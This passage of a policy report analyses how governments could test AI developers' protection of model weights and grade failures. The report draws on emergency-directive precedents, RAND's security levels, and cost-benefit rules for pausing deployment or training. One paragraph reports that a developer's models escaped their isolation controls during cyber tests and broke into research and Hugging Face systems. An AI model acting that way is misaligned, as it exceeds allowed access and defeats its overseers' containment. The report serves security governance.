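| March 1 | Reset the passwords of linked accounts twice, revoke their access tokens and report again |
| Before reconnecting a product | Wipe and rebuild it with supported software, then replace exposed passwords, keys and certificates |

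CISA went further because some hackers had bypassed the temporary fixes and were hiding their traces from the detection tool. It told agencies to assume that hackers had compromised the linked accounts. Agencies could reconnect when they had completed the rebuild, rather than on a set date.

Ivanti reported another flaw on February 8, and CISA replaced the order with a second version the next day, according to FedRAMP's *Supplemental Direction v2 CISA Emergency Directive 24-01* (2024). FedRAMP is the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use.

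CISA has issued several similar orders since:

- In September 2025, CISA told agencies to collect forensic data from certain Cisco security devices, check them for break-ins and disconnect those that Cisco no longer supported. The hackers' access could survive a restart or an upgrade.
- In October 2025, CISA ordered agencies to secure their devices from the technology company F5, because a state-linked group had broken into the company's systems and taken some of its source code, as FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) reported.
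- On February 25, 2026, CISA gave agencies until the next night to list their Cisco wide-area networking systems, and until 5 pm on February 27 to update them, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026). Agencies also had to collect forensic evidence and investigate possible break-ins, Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws* reported. Two weeks later, CISA (2026) added further actions and another report.

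Short deadlines are now routine. A standing order from June 2026 requires agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and technology professionals. The order does not bind federal contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that run or support their systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). In late October, CISA gave agencies until that Thursday to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that hackers were already exploiting the flaws, though *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said the extent of successful attacks was unclear.

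The F5 case is the closest parallel to a theft of model weights, because the thieves took a company's secret files, including source code. CISA could order agencies to protect themselves against whatever the thieves learned from the code, but it could not recover the code.

These precedents have limits. CISA's power covers civilian federal agencies and systems that others run on their behalf. It could reach a service that an AI developer operates for such an agency, but not the developer's own research machines. Twelve days of temporary fixes before disconnection would be far too long for weights that someone could copy in an afternoon. Under the Ivanti order, agencies reported their own progress, and no outsider had to test the result.

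### RAND's security levels

If testers reach the weights, how alarming that is depends on which attackers they were imitating. RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal weights and introduces a scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should probably stop. Developers and researchers now use this scale widely.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
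| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

If testers with the skills of an SL2 attacker reach the weights, the developer needs to block their route quickly, because thousands of people could probably do the same and some may already have tried. If the testers needed the resources of a major intelligence agency, few others could repeat the attack. Those few are the hardest to detect, so this result calls for a more thorough search for earlier intrusions.

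RAND wrote in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* likewise puts current best practice below that level. Mock attackers in an SL5-strength test would therefore probably defeat any developer today, and a government that treated every such defeat as an emergency would face one at every developer it tested. The government would learn more by testing each developer at the level that developer says it has reached.

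RAND offered its lists of protections as a guide for security teams rather than a standard, and the experts it interviewed disagreed more about the higher security levels. Some thought SL3 protections would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### Temporary protections for weights

The table compares seven measures. The times are rough estimates for a developer that has prepared in advance.

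| Measure | What it protects against | How soon it can work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke and reissue credentials | Use of stolen passwords, keys and accounts | Minutes for one account, days for all of them | Staff lose access and automated jobs fail |
| Cut staff access | Insiders and hijacked staff accounts | Hours | Slower research and repairs |
| Require two people to approve access | One dishonest or hijacked person | Hours by hand, longer in software | Delays, including during emergencies |
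| Limit outbound data | Bulk copying over the network | Minutes for a full block, months for new hardware | Interference with legitimate traffic |
| Reduce the number of copies | Theft from weaker or forgotten sites | Days | Less spare capacity |
| Move weights to a stronger site | Weaknesses of the present site | Days if the site exists, otherwise months or years | Construction, and risk during the transfer |
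| Take weights offline | Theft over a network | Minutes to hours | Lost service or research time |

#### Accounts and people

The first step is to disable the account that the testers used, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that developers prepare for such rapid revocation. The developer also has to end any open sessions, because a person who has logged in may stay connected after the password changes. Replacing every other credential the intruder could have seen takes longer. The developer should rebuild affected machines first, since an intruder who still controls one may be able to read the new passwords too.

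Staff should save the logs before they wipe anything. A hurried rebuild could close the route to the weights but also destroy the only evidence of who had used it.

For SL3, RAND suggested letting no more than 20 people make copies of the weights and no more than 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Some of its experts wanted the total in the low tens, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or unworkable. That dispute matters less in an emergency, because a developer can limit access to 20 people for a week and restore it for those whose work suffers.

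Two-person approval would stop a thief who has hijacked one account, unless the thief can bypass it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), requires such approval for critical operations on the most sensitive models. Under the federal guidance that the draft builds on, organisations should consider the risk of such a rule when safety requires an immediate response. A developer can avoid that problem by requiring two people to grant access but only one to revoke it.

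#### Outbound data

A limit on outbound data works even if nobody knows how the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network connections. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic already uses such limits.

RAND gave the example of a research server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take about 285 years. RAND advised developers to assume that a thief could need only a tenth of the file or less, since compressed or partial weights may still work well. Copying a tenth would take more than 28 years.

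Limits are much harder to apply to machines that serve the public. If 100 million people each receive 10 kilobytes of text a day, the service legitimately sends out a terabyte daily, as much as the whole model. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether limits could work without badly harming legitimate use. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a partial answer. Because text compresses much better than weights do, developers could compress replies and set tighter limits. They can't finish that engineering work on the first night, but they can quickly impose a full block on research machines, which for a day or two mainly interrupts work.

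#### Copies and sites

Deleting copies of the weights leaves fewer sites to defend. If each site had an independent 2% chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18% with ten sites and about 8% with four. These figures are invented. The benefit is smaller if all the sites share a weakness, because a thief who can enter one can enter the rest. Deleting a copy does nothing about a theft that has already happened.

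Moving the weights is attractive only if a better site is ready. Thiergart and colleagues propose isolated enclaves with no connection to outside networks, hardware limits on outbound data and two-person control of entry. Developers would have to plan the buildings and special hardware years ahead. The task force behind the draft wants them to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is fast for such a project but too slow to help in the first week. Moving the weights also creates another copy and exposes it in transit.

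#### Taking weights offline

The developer has to disconnect every machine that holds the weights, or at least every one that an intruder could reach by the route used in the exercise. Switching off the chatbot does not protect the weights if the storage servers stay connected.

The consequences of disconnecting a model depend heavily on which model it is. An unreleased model has no customers, so disconnecting it mainly delays research. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns about $55 million a day, and taking all its public models offline could put most of that at risk and would also hurt customers who depend on them.

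A developer should take the public service offline if it sees signs of copying in progress, or if it cannot close the route to the weights within about an hour. If it has closed the route and the service runs on separate machines with separate accounts, it has good reason to leave the service on while the search continues.

None of these measures fully protects what the developer's staff know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An intruder who reached the weights may also have read the research notes, so the search has to cover both.

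### An invented case: the contractor's account

Suppose a contractor maintains storage software for a developer. At 10 am on a Tuesday, government testers take over the contractor's account and reach a one-terabyte copy of the developer's best unreleased model. The copy is left over from a research project that ended months ago and is stored in a rented data centre. The testers copy nothing. They open a harmless marker file beside the weights to prove they had access, then phone the developer's head of security.

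The developer and the government agreed on the following deadlines before the test. They had to, because no US law would impose them afterwards.

| Deadline | Action | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Disable the account and end its open sessions | The testers, by trying to get in again |
| One hour | Block all outbound data from the machines holding the copy | The data centre's operator, from its own equipment |
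| One hour | Save the logs where the contractor and ordinary administrators cannot alter them | A security engineer who does not manage those machines |
| One day | List every copy of the weights and every account with similar access | An internal auditor, by searching the network independently |
| One day | Suspend those accounts, or require a second person to approve each use | The testers, by trying a sample |
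| One day | Search recent records for large or unusual transfers | An outside forensic firm |
| One week | Delete surplus copies, rebuild affected machines and replace exposed credentials | The testers and the auditor |
| One week | Finish the search and report what it could not cover | The forensic firm, in a report to the developer's board and the government |

One person carries out each measure and another confirms it. This takes little effort and catches honest mistakes, such as an engineer disabling the contractor's main account but forgetting a second one. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) includes a chart of roles and responsibilities for such incidents, which a developer can fill in before the test to prevent arguments about who does what during the response.

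The testers must also hand over a precise record of what they did and when. Without it, the forensic firm could mistake their activity for a real intruder's, or dismiss a real intruder's activity as part of the test.

The forgotten copy is a more serious problem than the account. RAND's SL2 protections already include tracking copies across the network, and RAND recommends at SL3 that suppliers with sensitive access be as secure as the developer. A developer that claimed SL3 would have to explain both failures, and the auditor should expect to find other forgotten copies.

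The search will probably not settle whether anyone stole the weights. Suppose the contractor's account could reach them for 200 days, but detailed network records go back only 90. If the firm finds nothing suspicious in those 90 days, it still cannot rule out a theft in the other 110. The data centre's billing records might reveal a terabyte leaving in one night, but would be much less likely to reveal the same amount leaving at 9 gigabytes a day.

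The forensic firm should therefore report one of three findings: it found evidence of theft, it found no evidence and the records were complete, or it found no evidence but the records were incomplete. Developers will be tempted to announce the last finding as if the records had been complete.

In the Ivanti case, CISA dealt with similar uncertainty by telling agencies to assume the worst and reset everything. A developer can reset its passwords, but it cannot reset a stolen model. If the records are incomplete, it can tell the government which model may have been stolen and what that model can do, so that officials can prepare for its misuse. It should also keep detailed records for longer, since storing another 110 days of them costs very little compared with the harm of not knowing whether a model was stolen.

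## Grading the failure and restricting deployment or training

A developer can close the contractor's account within an hour, but rebuilding the network behind it may take months. The weights remain poorly protected during that time, and the government has to decide whether the developer may keep selling, using and training its models as before. That decision should depend partly on how serious the failure was.

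### A severity scale for failed weight protections

No government has announced a way to grade failures of this kind, so the scale here is only an illustration. It adapts the NRC's matrix for security findings, which rates a weakness by the harm it could do and how easily an attacker could exploit it.

The impact depends on the model and on how much of it a thief could have copied before staff cut the connection.

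| Impact | What a thief could have taken |
|---|---|
| Low | A part too small to use, or a model no more dangerous than ones anyone can download |
| Medium | A usable copy of a model that gives criminals substantial help they cannot get from public models |
| High | A usable copy of a model that could help someone cause severe harm |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. RAND advised developers to assume that a tenth of the file might be enough for a usable copy, so the scale treats a tenth as if it were the whole file.

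Evaluators should judge how dangerous the model is without its safeguards. Someone who steals the model can run it without the developer's classifiers and can often train it to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI's framework calls for testing versions of a model that hardly ever refuse. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, also called for tests without safety training because the model could be stolen.

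OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. In other tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The refusal rate is reassuring about the public service, but the working attacks are a better guide to what a thief could do with the model's weights.

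Three criteria determine how easy the weakness was to exploit:

| Criterion | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill the attack needed | State-sponsored groups | Organised criminals or insiders | Amateurs or ordinary professional hackers |
| How long the weakness existed | Less than a week | A week to three months | More than three months |
| Whether anyone noticed | Staff noticed in time to stop the copying | Staff noticed too late | Nobody noticed until the testers told them |

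The time limits are much shorter than the NRC's because a thief can copy a whole model within hours. Like the NRC, the assessor averages the levels and rounds to the nearest whole number. The two ratings together determine the grade, which ranges from 1 (least serious) to 4.

| Impact | Ease I | Ease II | Ease III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 4 |

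A high-impact failure gets at least a 2 on this scale, even if the weakness is hard to exploit, whereas the NRC would give such a weakness its lowest colour. The stricter grade makes sense because a developer cannot recover a stolen model, and the few groups capable of a very difficult theft may also have the most reason to try.

### Two invented failures

Suppose the testers who took over the contractor's account were imitating ordinary professional hackers, and got in with a password he had also used on another website. They reached a complete copy of the developer's best unreleased model, and evaluators conclude that the model could help someone cause severe harm. The account had access for 200 days, and the developer learned of the problem only when the testers phoned. The impact is high and all three criteria are at level III, so the failure gets a 4.

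At a second developer, testers imitate a leading intelligence agency. They spend four months getting a doctored component into a new server, which the developer installs nine days before the attack. They use the server to reach a model as dangerous and as large as the first developer's. An alarm goes off, and staff disconnect the server six minutes later. At one gigabit per second, a thief would have copied 45 gigabytes in those six minutes, less than a twentieth of the one-terabyte file.

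The second failure gets a 1 because the stolen part of the file is probably too small to use, the attack needed a state's resources, and staff stopped it in time. If engineers later showed that a twentieth of the file was useful, the impact would be high and the grade would rise to 2. The testers reached the weights at both developers, so a pass-or-fail system would have given both the same grade.

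Averaging can make grades too lenient. If the contractor's account had been open for only three days, the levels would be III, I and III, which average 2.33 and round to II. The grade would fall to 3, although three days is more than enough time to copy the model. A government could fix this by ignoring duration whenever an ordinary hacker could have taken a usable copy unnoticed.

Grades 1 and 2 would call for repairs and a check that they worked. At grades 3 and 4, the government would also consider restricting the developer. Any grade should be provisional until the developer and the testers understand the cause, and it should not depend on whether a mock attack or an ordinary audit exposed the weakness.

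### What each restriction changes

A restriction can make existing weights harder to steal or delay the creation of weights that would be more valuable to a thief. The table compares five options.

| Restriction | What it changes | What stays exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt public access | Misuse and imitation through the public service | Weights stored on the same network | Customers lose the service |
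| Halt internal use | How many people, programs and machines handle the weights | Stored copies | Slower research, including safety research |
| Bar copies at new sites | Growth in the number of places to attack | Existing copies | Less capacity to serve customers |
| Stop a training run | Creation of a more capable model | Current models and the unfinished one | Idle chips and a later release |
| Bar the next larger run | Creation of a more capable model later on | Everything that exists now | A later release |

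#### Public access and internal use

Halting public access is the most visible restriction, but it is usually the least useful against theft. It stops people from misusing the model through the public service or training another model on its answers. But it does not stop a hacker who can reach the server where the weights are stored. When Anthropic switched off two models for 19 days in June 2026, that step alone would not have hindered anyone with access to its stored weights.

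There are two exceptions. If the hacker's route runs through the machines that serve customers, disconnecting those machines removes the route. Closing the service also ends the customer traffic that makes limits on outbound data difficult to set, so the developer can block nearly all outbound data. In both cases the protection comes from changes to the network, and the developer may be able to make some of these changes while serving customers from other machines.

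Halting internal use protects the weights more than restricting customer access does, because researchers and their software often have closer access to them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls for work on Astra, including better weight protections and encryption. In August 2026, the company paused internal activities that did not yet meet these controls and let the others continue.

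Internal restrictions can also protect against the model itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its research infrastructure. They also broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A model with those skills and enough freedom could try to reach the weights much as a human intruder would.

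#### Copies at new sites

Barring new copies is cheap and easy to check. In the earlier invented example, a developer that grew from four sites to ten would raise its yearly chance of a theft from about 8% to about 18%. Barring new copies would prevent that increase but would not reduce the risk at the four existing sites. It suits a developer whose sites share a weakness that will take months to repair, since new sites would probably have it too.

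#### Training

Stopping a training run does not make a developer's existing models harder to steal. A thief could also still take the run's latest checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model saved during training. But if the developer trains for another three months on a weak network, the same hackers could steal a later checkpoint, which will generally be more capable and more valuable.

Pausing a training run until the developer can protect the resulting model would be like refusing to let a new reactor load fuel until its guards can defend it. The NRC cannot eliminate an existing reactor core after a failed exercise, but an AI developer can delay creating the next model attackers could target. The developer can later resume the run from its last checkpoint, so a pause need not waste the work already done.

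Barring the next larger run costs less, especially if the developer has not yet reserved the chips. It also gives the developer a clear deadline, because repairing the network before the planned start date avoids any delay. This suits repairs that involve new buildings or hardware. It does not help if the current run is about to produce a much more dangerous model.

The rule also needs a sensible definition of "larger". If it counted only computing operations, a developer could use better algorithms to train a stronger model with the same amount of computing. Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with this by using "effective compute", which accounts for both the amount of computing and improvements in algorithms. A ban should also cover reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, because it can make an existing model considerably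 more capable.

### A simple cost test

A government should impose a restriction if its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

**Fall in the monthly probability of theft × loss from a theft > monthly cost of the restriction**

The loss from a stolen model should include harm to everyone, with deaths and injuries given a money value. The cost of a restriction should include what customers and researchers lose as well as the developer's lost revenue. A developer that did this calculation for itself would have little reason to count a stolen model's harm to strangers, so it would tend to restrict itself too little.

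Delaying training needs a slightly different calculation, because it affects the loss from a theft rather than the probability of one. The benefit of each month's delay is the monthly probability of theft multiplied by the *extra* loss that stealing the better model would cause. If the repairs still finish on time, each month's delay means the better model spends one less month under weak protections.

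Suppose, using invented figures, that the first developer needs six months to rebuild its storage network and that the chance of a theft is 2% a month until then. Theft of its current best model, which it has now released, would cause $20 billion of harm. A training run is about to overtake that model, and theft of the resulting model would cause $50 billion of harm, or $30 billion more.

| Restriction | Probability used | Loss used | Monthly benefit | Monthly cost | Worth imposing? |
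|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt public access | Falls by 0.1 percentage points | $20 billion | $20 million | $1.5 billion | No |
| Halt internal use | Falls by 0.5 points | $20 billion | $100 million | $150 million | No |
| Bar copies at new sites | 0.4 points lower than with the new sites | $20 billion | $80 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Stop the training run | Stays at 2% | $30 billion extra | $600 million | $400 million | Yes |

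Given these numbers, the government should let customers keep using the service, but bar new copies of the model and stop the training run. Halting all internal use is a close call, but a partial halt might be justified. For instance, suspending the riskiest third of internal work would be worthwhile if it brought most of the benefit of a full halt.

The benefits of these measures overlap, so the government should recalculate after each one. If quick measures such as banning new copies cut the monthly chance of theft to 1%, stopping the training run would be worth only $300 million a month and would no longer pass the cost-benefit test.

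#### When the loss is uncertain

The loss from a theft is the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on who steals the model, what they do with it and how well others can respond. If stopping the run costs $400 million a month and the chance of theft is 2% a month, stopping is worthwhile when the extra loss from a theft is more than $20 billion. Plausible estimates of that loss could be well above or well below $20 billion.

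| Extra loss if someone steals the new model | Monthly benefit of stopping the run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $100 million | Continue training |
| $30 billion | $600 million | Stop |
| $200 billion | $4 billion | Stop |

Suppose officials think there is a 70% chance that the first figure is right, 25% for the second and 5% for the third. If they used only the most likely figure, they would continue. But the average weighted by these probabilities is $21 billion, which makes stopping worth $420 million a month, slightly more than it costs.

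If the officials lower the chance of the worst case from 5% to 3% and raise the chance of the mildest to 72%, the average falls to $17.1 billion and the benefit to $342 million, which changes the answer. Nobody can reliably tell a 5% chance of such a disaster from a 3% chance, so the formula cannot settle a case this close. It does show what the disagreement is about, which is more useful than arguing over whether security matters.

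In a close case, a short pause with a fixed review date is probably better than either extreme, because the government can end a pause if the danger turns out smaller than it thought, but it cannot undo a theft. The developer cannot recover the time lost to a pause, however, so this argument supports a pause of weeks much better than one of a year.

The probability of theft is also uncertain, but tests can narrow it down. For a developer with a 0.2% monthly chance of theft, the same pause would be worthwhile only if the extra loss exceeded $200 billion. The severity grade is a rough guide to both numbers, because it reflects how easy the weakness is to exploit, which affects the probability, and how dangerous the model is, which affects the loss.

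### What developers have promised

The leading developers have published policies on what they will do if their protections fall short. Since 2025, Anthropic has withdrawn its clearest promise to stop training, OpenAI has started rewriting its policy, and Google DeepMind has strengthened its security standard.

| Developer | Position in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Isolate or delete the weights, and pause training of equal or stronger models, until security met its standard | Keep existing protections or better, with promises of delay that depend on competitors |
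| OpenAI | Halt development at the highest danger level until it had specified suitable security controls | Paused and resumed work on Astra in August, with a new framework on the way |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended security levels for dangerous capabilities | A stricter security level, with approval required before general release |

#### Anthropic

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 2.2 was more specific. If a model needed the "ASL-3" security standard and Anthropic could not meet it immediately, the company would use an equally strong temporary measure, such as moving the model's weights to an isolated network, and would delete the weights if that failed.

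Anthropic also promised not to train models of equal or greater capability until it had met the security standard. The policy matched the restriction to the type of failure, so if the safeguards on the public service were inadequate, Anthropic might have to take a model off the market but could continue training as long as it met the security standard.

The promise had limits. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the company had met the standard. The policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival was creating serious risks without similar protections. The standard covered criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not state programmes that targeted Anthropic specifically.

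The May 2025 revision narrowed the standard further. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a minor footnote change that excluded sophisticated insiders, including anyone with continuing access to the systems that process weights. Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revised standard would still cover a criminal who hijacked the contractor's account, but it might not cover a dishonest contractor with the same access.

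Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. The company commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. However, it declines to commit to that level on its own.

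Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
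- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

A failed test of the contractor's account would not by itself trigger either promise. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so, but this is a weaker commitment than a promise to pause. The company has also added regular public reports on its models' risks, which should make poor security somewhat harder to hide.

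#### OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs security controls such as strict limits on access, continuous monitoring and outside audits. At the Critical level, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Like Anthropic, it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

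On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra's cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release, and said its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and confirmed the Critical rating on September 1.

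OpenAI continued smaller-scale development in those weeks under stricter controls. Whether that kept its promise depends on when those controls became good enough for a Critical model, which OpenAI itself judged. The pause, which followed the Hugging Face incident, was mainly a response to what the models might do rather than to a finding that outsiders could steal the weights.

Even so, the episode is the best available evidence that a leading developer can stop a major run, improve its security and start again within weeks. But OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

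Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. A revision at that point could make the promise more precise or remove it just as it starts to matter.

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's policy centres on "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. In February 2025, the company added recommended security levels for these to show where preventing theft mattered most (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), appeared on April 17, 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, welcomed its stricter "Security Level 2+" standard but criticised its thin governance section and its reliance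 on internal judgement.

According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, a company governance body must approve a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low) before a model with critical capabilities goes on general release. By then, the developer has finished training, and the weights may have been on its network for months.

### Proposals that tie deployment or training to security

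In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a testing system like the one the US Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify aircraft. Under the plan, the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The institute contrasts this with OpenAI's proposal from the same month, in which the evaluator cannot block a deployment.

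Blocking deployment makes sense when a model is dangerous in customers' hands, but it is a poor response to weak security because the developer could keep training and storing better models on the network that failed the test. If Congress adopted a system like Anthropic's, it would need to give the government some power over training as well.

OpenAI has since moved closer to that idea. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If those documents had to include the results of an outside attack on the developer's weight protections, a bad result could delay the run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and was still writing the framework at the time.

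The company also wants governments to require developers to secure their systems, and it has promised separate proposals on the pace of development. OpenAI accepts that it should slow the growth of capabilities if that is necessary to meet certain safety standards. A legislator could cite that position to support a training restriction, though it doesn't specify which standards count or who decides whether a developer has met them.

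The AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI might develop, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American developers would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models and worse algorithms to steal. This argument supports slowing every developer, whether or not they have failed a test, but it is most persuasive for those with the weakest security, since their models are the easiest to steal.

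Anthropic's abandoned 2025 rule still ties training to the security of model weights more clearly than any other. A government could revive it with two changes. Independent testers, rather than the company's executives, would judge whether the security was good enough, and the rule would apply to every developer with a sufficiently dangerous model.

### Objections to restrictions

#### Harm to users

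Restrictions can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. A complete shutdown would affect many more users, including hospitals and small companies that relied on the model.

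This is a good reason to leave public access alone in most cases, and the cost test supports the same conclusion. Stopping a training run takes nothing away from current users, but it makes them wait longer for a better model. That delay could be a serious loss if the model would help defenders find software flaws before criminals do. The government should take the delay into account, and could reduce it by exempting training that mainly serves security research, if the developer can do it on a separate and better-protected network.

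#### Advantage to less secure rivals

Anthropic said it dropped the unconditional pause mainly because, if one developer stops while others continue without strong protections, the least careful companies will set the pace. It argued that the developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry.

On lead time alone, Anthropic's argument is stronger than the reply that a theft also helps rivals. If a rival is six months behind, a one-month pause lets it catch up by as much as one month. A theft would let it catch up by all six, but with a 2% monthly chance of theft, the expected loss is only 0.12 months. The pause protects the developer's lead only if the chance of theft is above about 17% a month.

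The case for a pause therefore has to rest on the harm a thief could do with the model. That harm could be large, because the thief might be a criminal group or a government with no comparable model, rather than a rival developer. Such a thief would gain far more than six months and could remove the safeguards that even a careless company would probably keep.

The objection is also weaker against a law than against a voluntary promise. If every American developer faces the same test, the restriction falls on those with poor security, and the more secure companies benefit. Anthropic itself thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to govern all the relevant developers. An American law would not reach foreign developers, so the government should count any lead they might gain as a disadvantage of a pause.

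#### Incentives to weaken the test

The more a failed test costs developers, the harder they will fight to make the test easy. If failure can stop a training run and cost a developer $400 million a month, spending $10 million to dispute the testers' methods could be worth it. The developer might also lobby for weaker mock attackers, or avoid looking for weaknesses it would have to disclose. The nuclear industry pressed for control of its own exercises when a licensee had much less to lose.

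Weaker consequences alone would not solve this, because developers also dislike bad publicity and expensive repairs. A better approach is to separate the test from the penalty as far as possible. The testers would report what they reached and how, and a different office would set the grade and decide on restrictions after the developer explained the cause. Developers that found and reported their own weaknesses could get more time to repair them before restrictions began, unless an ordinary hacker could still reach the weights.

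Requiring a developer to pass a test before it starts its next large training run can also help. The developer then has a reason to ask for the test early and fix whatever the testers find. It also has less reason to fight a failing result, because delaying a run that has not started costs much less than stopping thousands of chips halfway through one. It would still prefer an easy test, so the government has to choose the attackers and the route.

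## Retesting a developer and lifting restrictions

A government that stops a developer's training run should set the conditions for restarting it at the same time. Otherwise the developer has to negotiate to get the restriction lifted, as Anthropic did in June 2026, when no published rule set out what would satisfy the Commerce Department. The United States already has two systems for restricting defence contractors with poor security, and they lift those restrictions in very different ways.

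### Losing a facility clearance

Under Part 117 of Title 32 of the federal regulations, a company needs a facility clearance before its staff can see classified information. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* describes two measures the responsible security agency can take against a company with a clearance.

| | Invalidation | Revocation |
|---|---|---|
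| Grounds | Left to the security agency | The company cannot or will not protect classified information, or cannot comply with the security rules |
| New classified contracts | The company may not bid for them or receive them | None, because the company has no clearance |
| Existing classified work | Continues if the contracting agency agrees | Ends |
| Classified material | The company may keep what its continuing work needs | The company returns it or disposes of it as instructed |
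| Way back | No procedure, test or deadline in the section | Apparently a new clearance, which needs a sponsor |

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for particular work that requires access. After a revocation, a company that had fully repaired its security might therefore still be unable to regain its clearance until someone wanted to hire it.

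Invalidation is a useful model for AI because it blocks new work but can allow existing work to continue. The government could similarly bar a developer from new training runs while letting it keep serving its current models. But the contracting agency decides whether existing work continues, and it usually wants that work finished. A defence department that relied on a developer's model would have the same bias, so someone else should decide whether the developer can keep serving it.

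Revocation is harder to copy. The government can demand its classified documents back, but model weights belong to the developer.

### Conditional certification

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information. The rules, as eCFR reproduces them, have three levels.

| Level | What the company must meet | Who assesses it | How often |
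|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic safeguards | The company | Every year |
| 2 | A federal standard, scored out of 110 | The company or a private assessor, depending on the contract | Every three years |
| 3 | 24 further requirements | Government assessors | Every three years |

At Level 1 the company must meet every requirement. At Levels 2 and 3 it can receive a conditional status despite some gaps if it has an acceptable plan for closing them, and it can win contracts while it carries out the plan. Some gaps are too serious to leave for later. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, a company seeking conditional status at Level 3 must score at least 80% and already have a security operations centre and an incident response team, among other things.

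The company then has 180 days to close the gaps and pass a closeout assessment, which covers only the requirements it failed. If it misses the deadline, the conditional status expires. The government can then use its standard contractual remedies on any current contract that requires the status. The company also becomes ineligible for new contracts at that level for the same computer system until it earns a new status.

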